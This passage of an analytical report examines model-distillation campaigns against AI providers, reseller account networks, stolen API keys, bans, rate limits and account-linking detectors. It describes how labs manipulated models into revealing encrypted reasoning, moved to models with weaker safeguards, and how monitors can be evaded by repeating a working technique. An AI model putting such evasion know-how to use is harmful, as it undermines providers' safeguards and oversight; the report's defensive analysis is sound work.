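| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
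| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | – | no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the counts cover different periods. Still, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so it clearly could still get accounts.

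Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic has measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. It hid its control of the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool by using home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

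The sellers of fake Twitter accounts needed about two weeks to restock after a mass ban, but Alibaba already had replacement accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts first, so that it can ban them all together. This should work better than banning accounts one at a time, but only if Anthropic finds the replacement accounts before the abuser needs them.

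The American government has made similar accusations. In a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's brand outside China) had been copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also said that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

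The advisory supports the companies' claims, but some of its details can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either of those came out. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that began by the first week of July and aimed to extract the private reasoning the company's models produce before they answer. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing that reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into stored conversations.

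OpenAI has also been banning whole networks of coordinated accounts. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that the company bans several thousand to tens of thousands of these accounts in a week, and that the rate rose sharply over the summer. Like Anthropic's and Meta's counts, this number doesn't show how well the bans work.

### How resellers stay in business

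A reseller gives each customer a key to its own service and keeps a stock of accounts with the AI provider, some opened under false identities and others accessed with stolen API keys. If the provider bans one account, the reseller's software can send requests through another, and the customer may notice only a short delay.

The accounts are spread across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude, so no single company can shut down the whole network. The labs don't always need a reseller. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese AI companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscription has a fixed price, so heavy use makes each request cheaper. The agencies recommend looking for accounts that use far more than their subscription would normally support, and for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

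Some resellers also sell their customers' conversations, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. A lab that buys transcripts doesn't need its own Claude accounts, so Anthropic can't stop it with a ban.

MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect training data. This is plausible, but the lack of Chinese models is weak evidence for it, because people in China can buy those models directly and have little reason to use a reseller.

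The customers range from AI labs to academics, life scientists and the studio behind the fake dating profiles. Some people use these networks without knowing it. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from their own models.

In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, which is what a casual user might send. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, tried to use Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance data about a person in Chengdu, but the data went to an American company.

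Because customers share accounts, one ban can affect a lab, a scientist and a student at once. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Sharing also helps the provider, because a ban can cut off abusers it hasn't identified. Anthropic says general enforcement against resellers often catches accounts like those the dating-app studio used.

But the student loses access too, and he can't appeal because he has no account of his own. Shared accounts also help the reseller recover, because many paying customers are waiting for service to resume and their fees help pay for new accounts. Even if one lab gave up on Claude, the reseller would still have reason to replace its accounts, and another lab could use them.

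### Stolen API keys

Security researchers call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking". Sysdig, a cloud security company, introduced the term in May 2024 after finding thieves using stolen cloud credentials to reach models including Claude. It estimated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. The group had collected keys that Microsoft's customers accidentally exposed online and used them to enter Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. It then sold access, with instructions for getting around the safeguards, and some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft seized a website the group depended on and, two months after suing, named four of the group's developers. Microsoft said members began to blame each other. The case disrupted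 that group, but other thieves could still find exposed keys.

A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it, used one victim's key for about three weeks. The key came from the victim's software suppliers. The attacker used it to break into a French retail chain, probe a digital identity company and continue an attack on a nonprofit.

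A provider can stop this kind of theft by cancelling the key and letting the victim create a new one, with no need for a ban. But it may not learn of the theft in time, because a company that already uses AI heavily may not notice a thief's extra requests until the bill arrives, if at all. Thieves can act much faster. One affiliate's software automatically checked the secrets it found and sent the working ones to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 categories. Losing one key probably makes little difference to someone with such a large supply of working secrets.

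### Zhipu's change of target

Zhipu provides the clearest evidence that abusers move to other models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it wanted to copy the hacking skills of the leading American models. It first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but Fable's cybersecurity safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up.

Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. They used the other lab's model to solve security exercises and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

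This is stronger evidence of displacement than the British fraud figures, because the same people changed targets and Anthropic knows why. It is only one case, but it suggests that good safeguards at one company may do little to stop a determined lab. Anthropic protected Fable's hacking skills, but Zhipu got similar training data from a competitor, so GLM-5.3 may have ended up almost as capable as it would have been without Anthropic's safeguards.

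Zhipu also reacted differently to safeguards than to the risk of bans. In June, despite that risk, it had collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 by rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts. It switched to other models because of the safeguards on Fable, since changing accounts wouldn't have improved the answers.

Other abusers also use several models, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes as increasingly common. Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the deepfake detection company Resemble AI, told IT Brew (2025) that abusers were "hopping between models when they get banned". Some probably are, but one of OpenAI's examples is a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that returned to ChatGPT and used it to write prompts for other companies' video models.

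The dating-app studio similarly divided its work, using Claude for the conversations and other companies' models to make pictures and suggest replies for the human staff. These abusers were combining models rather than moving between them to escape bans. Still, someone who already has accounts at three companies can easily keep working after one of them bans him.

### The October 2026 defences

The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is especially useful for training another model. Anthropic tested this by training a student model on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8. The student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, when trained with the full reasoning and 71.8% when trained with only summaries of it, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, students trained on exact reasoning also did better than those trained on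 summaries.

Anthropic already encrypted Claude's reasoning. The customer's software sends the encrypted reasoning back with each new request in a conversation so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. The labs had found that they could make Claude decrypt the reasoning and write it out by altering other parts of the conversation.

The main change described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* is that the API now checks whether anyone has altered the conversation that led to a piece of reasoning. If so, it returns an error, or leaves out the reasoning if the customer has chosen that option. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it.

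Anthropic also improved the classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, and says they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep trying now face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic charges for the blocked requests. At the same time, it banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new defenses have cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times less reasoning.

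### How much of the reduction came from bans?

Anthropic doesn't say how much each measure contributed. Bans alone seem unlikely to explain the large reduction, because Anthropic was already banning these networks earlier in the year, while the recorded campaigns were growing. The reduction came only after Anthropic changed how the API handles reasoning and strengthened the classifiers.

Internal OpenAI tests that used AI models as attackers give a cleaner measure of what such changes can do. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The benchmark measures resistance to extraction, not how quickly OpenAI bans attackers. Real labs may also be more inventive than the test, as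 one of them tried more than twelve thousand techniques on Claude.

Bans probably still helped, because Anthropic's changes made some accounts hard to replace. On Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, the check for altered conversations applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. An older account is therefore more useful to a distiller, just as older Twitter accounts were more useful to spammers. When Anthropic bans an older account, the reseller can open another, but the check will apply to the new one.

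A ban also makes it harder for a lab to use the encrypted reasoning it has already collected, if the model ties reasoning to the account that produced it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both rules apply to every account, old or new.

Comparing models with and without the new check would help separate its effect from that of bans and classifiers. Anthropic still sells models without the check, and the same bans apply to accounts that use them. If harvesting fell just as much on those models, that would suggest bans and classifiers caused more of the decline. The check would be the more likely cause if harvesting fell only on the models that have it. If harvesting rose on the older models, that would mean labs had moved to them, as Zhipu did.

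### What remains untested

The 90–99% figure covers only the extraction that Anthropic can recognise, so it might not include a lab with a successful new technique. Anthropic also published the figure six weeks after the new-account rule began, which may be too soon to show a recovery. Spam took four months to recover after the McColo shutdown.

Losing 99% of the reasoning also doesn't mean losing 99% of the benefit, because labs can still train on Claude's answers and on summaries of its reasoning. Anthropic's student model scored 71.8% when trained on summaries, less than nine points below its score with the full reasoning. We would need its score before training to work out how much of the benefit remains.

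Nobody has shown what happened to the traffic that Anthropic turned away. According to 许, Anthropic warned that attackers would move to models with weaker protection unless other companies built similar defences. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* now describes comparable measures, which leaves labs with fewer good alternatives.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend another approach, secretly giving suspected distillers slightly less useful answers. Gmail had a similar advantage over Hotmail when it accepted spam and quietly put it in the junk folder. But the agencies also say that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures. An honest customer treated this way would probably be worse off than if he were banned, because he wouldn't know anything was wrong and so couldn't appeal.

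The companies also have a financial reason to do less, because they can profit from distillers who pay their bills, whereas a bank loses money when it lets a card thief through. According to 许, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who were paying for trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for.

### Denials and criticism

In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese organisations of industrial-scale distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

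DeepSeek had already made a narrower denial when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1 in 2025. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but they accepted that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which could contain text from other AI systems. The denial came before the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, so it doesn't answer those accusations.

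Some critics accept that distillation happens but question how much it matters. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* responded to Anthropic's February post by calling the issue complex. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models.

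That seems right, because a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. Anthropic answers that, in its own research, distillation produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The accusers also want government action. Anthropic used its February post to argue for chip export controls, and OpenAI has called on Congress to pass legislation and strengthen export controls, according to 新智元.

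If distillation is the core of these labs' strategy, as the American agencies say, the new defences should make their next models fall further behind the American ones, unless the labs have found another source of reasoning to copy. If the labs keep up without such a source, the critics will have a stronger case.

O'Shei objects to defences that hide a model's reasoning. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning, and that it is often the first sign that an automated task is going wrong. If they can't see it, an AI agent may do more damage before anyone stops it. Researchers lose access to it too. Interconnects says that early research on reasoning models built on the reasoning that Google's Gemini used to display, and that Google probably hid it for fear of distillation. Hiding reasoning affects every customer, unlike a ban, which mostly affects the people who use the banned account.

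## How far do rate limits and bans raise the cost of abuse?

Rate limits and bans add very little to the cost per request for an abuser who needs millions of requests. If a fake account costs $5, the labs behind the 2026 distillation campaigns paid between a fraction of a cent and about nine cents extra per request. Someone planning serious harm may need only a hundred requests, so he can ignore the cost of each one. A ban can stop him only if he can't easily come back under another name.

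### What evasion adds to each request

Suppose an abuser pays *a* to obtain and verify an account, sends *r* requests a day through it, and keeps it for *L* days before the provider bans it. The abuser sends *rL* requests through the account, so it adds *a*/(*rL*) to the cost of each one. For example, a $5 account used for 100 requests a day for ten days adds half a cent to the cost of each request.

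| Change | Added cost per request |
|---|---|
| None ($5, 100 requests a day, ten days) | 0.5 cents |
| Account price falls to $2.50 | 0.25 cents |
| Account sends only 50 requests a day | 1 cent |
| Account lasts only five days | 1 cent |
| 50 requests a day and five days | 2 cents |

Banning abusive accounts twice as fast raises the cost of abuse as much as halving each account's rate limit. Faster bans are usually better, as long as they are accurate, because a lower limit also affects every honest customer who sends a lot of requests.

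A rate limit changes *r* only if the abuser would otherwise exceed it. Anthropic currently lets customers on its lowest standard tier send 1,000 requests a minute to the Claude Opus 4 models, or 1.44 million a day. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign against those models, each account sent about 860 a day, so Anthropic could cut its limit by 99.9% without affecting an account like that.

The same account would reach the tier's $500 monthly spending cap if each request cost about two cents, and long answers can easily cost more. Alibaba may have used thousands of accounts partly to stay under such caps and partly to avoid attention.

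### What the 2026 campaigns paid

Anthropic has published enough figures to work out the average number of exchanges per account in several distillation campaigns. The last column assumes that every account cost $5.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Added cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | 0.75 cents |
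| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,823 | 0.18 cents |
| Alibaba, one day at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 | 0.58 cents |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 | 1.9 cents |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | 9 cents |

The 24,000 accounts in the first row would have cost $120,000, which is a small expense for three AI labs. Alibaba's figure is based on its accounts lasting only one day. If they lasted ten days, the added cost would fall to 0.06 cents.

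The real price of an account could be quite different from $5, which is about what a phone verification code costs in the most expensive country in the Cambridge data. An account that has passed a government ID check would probably cost more. At $100 per account, the February campaigns would have cost an extra $2.4 million, or 15 cents per exchange.

For abusers who pay for their usage, the price of an account adds proportionally less to the bill the longer the account lasts. A $5 account adds 1% if the provider bans it after $500 of usage, and 10% if the ban comes after $50. Abusers can also lose more in unspent credit than they paid for the account. If a ban takes $20 of credit along with the $5 account, the total loss is $25.

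### What the counts leave out

Anthropic hasn't published how long the accounts lasted. An average of 667 exchanges per account could mean 667 in one day or about seven a day for three months. The lab's cost is the same either way, but faster bans would help the provider far more if accounts last for months.

In October, Anthropic said it had banned some accounts less than two hours after they began. At Alibaba's peak rate, an account that lasted two hours would send about 72 requests and add seven cents to the cost of each, twelve times what an account that lasted a day would add. We don't know how many of the bans were that fast.

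The averages could be wrong in either direction. They may leave out accounts that Anthropic banned before they sent anything, in which case the labs paid more. Resellers also share accounts among several customers, so the labs may have paid for only part of each account. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days. If the 273 accounts handled all of these exchanges, evasion added only 0.05 cents to the cost of each one.

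Abusers also have to find enough accounts. At 860 requests per account per day, Alibaba would need about 3,500 accounts at a time to send 3 million requests a day. If each account lasted ten days, it would need about 350 new ones every day, and if each lasted only one day, it would need about 3,500. A lab could easily afford them, but its supplier might not be able to open that many.

### The cost of looking ordinary

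An abuser who wants to avoid detection may have to waste requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured this by simulating distillation campaigns from public datasets and real chat logs, and training a small model on each. A campaign of 3,000 maths questions raised the model's score on a school maths test by 10.4 percentage points. Replacing half the questions with ordinary chat reduced that gain by about a quarter.

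The campaigns that escaped every detector kept at most 42% of the original gain. A lab would need more requests, and therefore more accounts, to make up the difference. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from one very small model and one test. Khilar also points out that a lab forwarding its own customers' requests, as Moonshot did, gets ordinary-looking requests without extra effort.

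A ban also doesn't take back what the abuser has already collected. Khilar's detectors typically caught an undisguised maths campaign in its first week. By then, the small model had gained 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 it would have gained from 10,000 questions.

This is a reason to judge accounts after very few requests. *D-ADD* (2025) proposes a detector that checks at most 64 recent queries from an account, and argues that attackers would need thousands of accounts to avoid it. Needing that many no longer seems like much of an obstacle, since Alibaba had nearly 5,000 accounts in one pool. But if the labs in the February report had been limited to 63 exchanges per account, they would have needed about 254,000 accounts instead of 24,000. At $5 each, their cost would have risen from $120,000 to about $1.3 million.

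Another approach is to make answers from different accounts hard to combine. *ADAGE* (2025) protects models that analyse networks, such as papers linked by citations, and return lists of numbers. It alters the numbers differently for each account, so an attacker using several accounts has to convert them to a common form before training a copy. Stealing the model with two accounts took about 162 times as much computing as training one from scratch, and with 20 accounts it took about 1,107 times as much.

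A chatbot's answers are harder to protect this way because a sentence means the same thing whichever account receives it. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's rule tying encrypted reasoning to the account that produced it.

### Making senders solve puzzles

Engineers once hoped to stop spam by requiring a little computation for each email instead of a fee. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message, an idea known as proof of work. In the best-known version, Hashcash, the computer tries different strings until a formula turns one into a binary code that starts with enough zeros. Each extra zero required doubles the average number of attempts, but the recipient can check the result with a single calculation.

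Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to stop spammers while leaving room for people who sent more legitimate email than average. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who bought his own computers. Each would cost about $1 a day to own, power and connect, and he would want another $1 a day per computer for his labour. They thought advertisers might pay up to 0.1 cents per email, as they had in the past. At that price, a computer covers its costs by sending 2,000 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to keep him from making a profit. A limit of 2,000 emails a day is 33 times the average for honest senders. But spammers could buy computers that solve puzzles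 four times as fast, and puzzles hard enough to stop them would cut the limit for honest senders to about eight times their average.

Spammers could also use stolen computers, which cost them almost nothing. If they controlled a million, each computer would have to be limited to 250 emails a day to keep spam down to 1% of legitimate mail. Each puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds, and the limit would be only about four times what legitimate senders average.

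Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Between 0.6% and 1.6% of them exceeded the daily limit, and between 5% and 13% exceeded the hourly limit, because people often switched on their computers shortly before sending their mail. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email wouldn't work.

The calculation for purchased computers now seems to overestimate spammers' income. It assumed, based on press reports, that about one spam message in 33,000 led to a sale, whereas the study of the Storm botnet found one in 12.4 million. At Storm's rate of income, even a one-second puzzle would make a purchased computer unprofitable. But Storm used stolen computers, so the calculation for those is more relevant. Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable for email, according to CircleID.

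*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses proof-of-work puzzles to slow down people who copy AI models. The provider estimates how much each account's queries have revealed about the model and gives harder puzzles to accounts that have learned more than an ordinary user would. In one test on a model that recognises handwritten digits, the puzzles increased the wait for an attacker who sent 10,000 unrelated pictures from 74 seconds to almost six hours. An ordinary user who sent the same number of queries waited only ten seconds longer than without the puzzles.

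This slows the attacker a lot but adds little expense. At Laurie and Clayton's price of $1 a day for a computer, six hours costs 25 cents, or 0.0025 cents per query. The attacker could also divide the work among several computers to finish sooner.

The puzzles barely slowed an attacker who sent ordinary pictures of digits. He waited 67 seconds instead of 59, and his copy was also the most accurate. A lab that collects Claude's answers to real customers' questions is in a similar position. Opening more accounts might also help an attacker, because the puzzles depend on what he has already learned through each account. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty separately for each query, but hadn't tested this.

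Computational puzzles make even less sense for a paid API than for email. They appealed to email engineers because nobody wanted to charge for email, but AI companies already charge for requests. These companies can make abuse more expensive by raising the price for suspicious accounts and keeping the money, instead of making customers waste electricity on puzzles.

### Bans as lost time

A rate limit hardly affects someone who needs only a hundred requests, because he can send them from one account in an afternoon, and $5 for an account is trivial. A ban may hinder him more, because he has to spend time getting another account and risks attracting attention.

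Clymer and colleagues include this lost time in their safety case, a structured argument that the risk from an AI model is below a stated level. It covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how these people's chance of success grows with time spent, and how long they are willing to keep trying. Testers then measure how much time the safeguards add.

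Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can get three a day, which would take him 20 days. If the developer bans him after every tenth answer, he has to replace his account five times. If each replacement takes two days, he finishes in 30 days. The bans stop anyone who would give up before then and delay everyone else by 10 days. The developer adds up the remaining risk and subtracts the risk that would exist without its model.

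In the main experiment, the developer doesn't ban testers, because banned testers would spend less time looking for weaknesses. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. Experts have to help set that penalty, because testers can't legally try every way of getting another account.

This estimate could decide the result. An attacker who uses a reseller may hardly notice a ban. In the example above, five bans would then delay him by only a few minutes instead of ten days. If he preferred his own accounts, $30,000 would buy 6,000 of them at $5 each. Clymer and colleagues let testers shop on black markets for ways around the model's refusals. Developers should investigate the market for accounts as carefully as the market for those methods.

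The model rests on six assumptions, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false. For instance, it treats each attempt as independent, although attackers may share a reseller or a technique. It also assumes that the AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. This leaves out the fear of arrest, which could make bans more effective than the model predicts.

The result also covers only one developer's contribution to the risk. If a banned attacker moves to an equally capable model from another company, the first developer's safety case may still hold, but the public is no safer. Clymer and colleagues also say this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

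### Catching one request in a hundred

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that fairly weak detection can be enough to stop an attacker who has to make many suspicious requests. It proposes removing sensitive biology from the main model and offering it through a separate service, where customers would have to provide identification, such as a passport. Several AI monitors would rate each request, and people would review the most suspicious 0.1%. The provider would ban anyone it caught and report them to the FBI.

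Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests and the provider has a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that all of them escape is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The provider therefore has a 99.4% chance of catching him before he finishes. The same calculation gives very different results for smaller numbers of requests:

| Requests needed | 1% chance of catching each | 5% chance | 20% chance |
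|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Redwood thinks a bioweapon would probably require hundreds of requests or more. It doubts that 1–30 very good answers would help much, but admits that its argument may depend on this. The person who used Claude to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses finished in about an hour. As models improve, attackers may also need fewer requests for the same help.

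The calculation assumes that each request gives the provider a fresh chance to catch the attacker. But a technique that gets past the monitors once will probably get past them again. In the extreme case, the monitors catch 5% of attackers on their first request and never catch the others, so sending 100 requests is no riskier than sending one. Redwood hopes bans will prevent attackers from practising enough to find a reliable technique, but attackers could still practise on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or through accounts they don't mind losing.

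Identity checks matter even more. An attacker who can open a new account after each ban would lose an average of five accounts per 100 requests at a 5% detection rate, and replacing them would cost $25. If he had used his real passport, being caught once could lead to prison, although police may not be able to arrest him in another country.

A large number of attackers would also weaken the protection. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one would escape is about 70%. Redwood Research suggests closing the service or greatly improving detection if more than three FBI investigations are open at once. This would work only if the company caught some attackers early enough to know there were many.

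Reviewers also need time to act before the attacker finishes. Redwood suggests pausing users who have many requests awaiting review. A strict rate limit could also help, even though ordinary limits don't. If the biology service allowed ten requests a day, an attacker who needed 100 would take ten days, and reviewers could check the first day's requests before he sent most of the others. He could get around the limit by using ten accounts, so the limit also depends on the identity checks.

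Redwood considers cybercrime easier to manage because criminals need far more requests to do catastrophic damage. It suggests that limiting criminals to 100,000 requests might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, which is $1,000 per request. Even if the criminals kept only 1% of that, roughly the ratio of spammers' income to the damage they caused, they would earn $10 per request, so an extra nine cents for fake accounts wouldn't discourage them.

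## Can a provider tell abuse from ordinary use by watching accounts?

Watching accounts is a good way to find groups of them that one operator controls, but a poor way to judge what a single customer intends. Honest customers vastly outnumber abusers, so even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than abusive ones. A provider usually needs an investigator and some evidence from outside the conversation before it imposes a serious ban.

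### Why accurate detectors flag honest customers

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to abusers. Its detector catches 95% of the abusers and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which means it wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It will flag 950 abusive accounts and 999 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is only 49%, so banning every flagged account would remove slightly more honest customers than abusers.

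| Abusers per million accounts | False positive rate | Abusers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

Precision falls as abuse gets rarer, even if the detector stays the same. This is a particular problem for biological weapons, because probably far fewer than one customer in a thousand is seeking them.

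Researchers often test detectors at higher false positive rates than these. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. Set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate AI model that read only the text caught 72.7%. At rates similar to the monitor's, a provider with a million accounts, 1,000 of them abusive, would flag 931 abusers and almost 50,000 honest customers. Because most flagged customers would be honest, a flag could justify a closer look at an account but not a ban.

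Errors also accumulate when a detector judges requests one at a time, so a provider that banned people after a single flag would lose its busiest customers first. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per request, an honest customer has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag after 100 requests and a 63% chance after 1,000. After 10,000 requests, a false flag is almost certain.

The provider could instead compare the number of flags with the number of requests. An honest account that sends 10,000 requests should get about ten false flags. If the mistakes were independent, fewer than one such account in a million would get 30. But mistakes tend to cluster, because a toxicologist whose question triggers the classifier will probably trigger it again with the next question.

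A person can often settle such cases by reading the conversations, but at half an hour per account, one investigator would need about six months to review the 1,949 flagged accounts in the first example.

A second signal can shorten the list of flagged accounts. Suppose 80% of the abusers use a payment card linked to earlier bans, but only 1% of honest customers do. Requiring both signals would leave 760 abusers and about ten honest customers on the list, so precision would rise to 99%. But the provider would miss 190 abusers that the detector had caught. The gain would be smaller if the same honest customers tended to trigger both signals, as a security researcher might by testing malware from behind a VPN.

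### What a provider can see

Content is the most direct evidence because it can show what the customer is trying to do. A provider can also look at how much an account uses the API, when it sends requests, who pays for it, and which internet connections it uses.

Request volume is easy to measure, but abusers can disguise it with little effort. An honest app with a few hundred users could easily send more requests than each of Alibaba's distillation accounts did.

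Payment and network details are harder to disguise across thousands of accounts. Anthropic found a second group of accounts belonging to a Chinese surveillance contractor because they shared infrastructure with the first group. It also caught a researcher who was planning experiments on bird flu. The researcher had connected through a rented American server and signed up with a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username.

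None of these details proves much alone. Plenty of honest people use privacy-focused email, and programmers often send requests from rented servers. Anthropic saw the same commercial VPN exit in two of its cases about Chinese state monitoring of dissent, but thousands of unrelated customers may share a single exit. The evidence is much stronger when many accounts share several unusual details.

### How linking accounts exposes a group

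Watching accounts worked well at Facebook, which used a system called SynchroTrap to look for accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time. Cao, Yang and colleagues describe the system in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014).

SynchroTrap counts actions by two accounts as a match if they involve the same target or internet address and happen within a set period, such as an hour. It then divides the number of matches by the number of distinct actions the two accounts took. If each account liked ten pages and eight of the likes matched, the pair took 12 distinct actions and their similarity is 8/12, or 67%. It groups accounts that are similar enough over a longer period, such as a week. Facebook's security team found that almost every account in a group of more than 200 was malicious.

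One like or login reveals little, but hundreds of strangers rarely like the same pages in the same hours all week. SynchroTrap, which looks for this kind of synchronized activity, found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns across Facebook and Instagram in August 2013. Security specialists checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the sampled accounts were malicious. In each of the three areas where Facebook already had detectors, those detectors had missed at least 70% of the accounts that SynchroTrap found.

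Spammers could avoid detection by spreading their actions over more time or more internet addresses, but that would cost them money and make them miss customers' deadlines. Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act through one internet address without being grouped together, but the expense is a better reason to think SynchroTrap is hard to evade. With one-hour periods over a week, their formula allows more than 10^49 accounts, so the limit is no practical obstacle.

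AI providers have a harder task because distillers' accounts don't need to like the same page or follow the same person, though they may still ask about similar things. To test whether a provider could find a distillation campaign from request topics alone, Khilar hid 50 campaign accounts among real chatbot users. A detector that compared accounts with one another found simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Detectors that judged each account separately found almost none.

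However, the campaign accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in those tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. Fifty campaign accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%.

Honest customers can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework problem, and a company may send similar requests from several accounts. Khilar simulated a customer using three or ten accounts to test the model on a standard set of maths questions. One detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, roughly as often as it did for distillation.

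*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) proposes comparing a whole window of traffic from many users with earlier windows of ordinary traffic, so the provider doesn't have to decide in advance which accounts belong together. After an alarm, the provider would know to look for a campaign, but investigators would still have to work out whom to ban.

Request timing can help providers identify abusive accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, starts with a few accounts that the provider already knows are abusive and looks for others controlled by the same software. For example, eight programs might share 40 API keys, each sending a request, waiting for the answer, and then sending another with a different key. At most eight keys would be busy at any moment, and whenever one fell idle, another would soon become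 busy.

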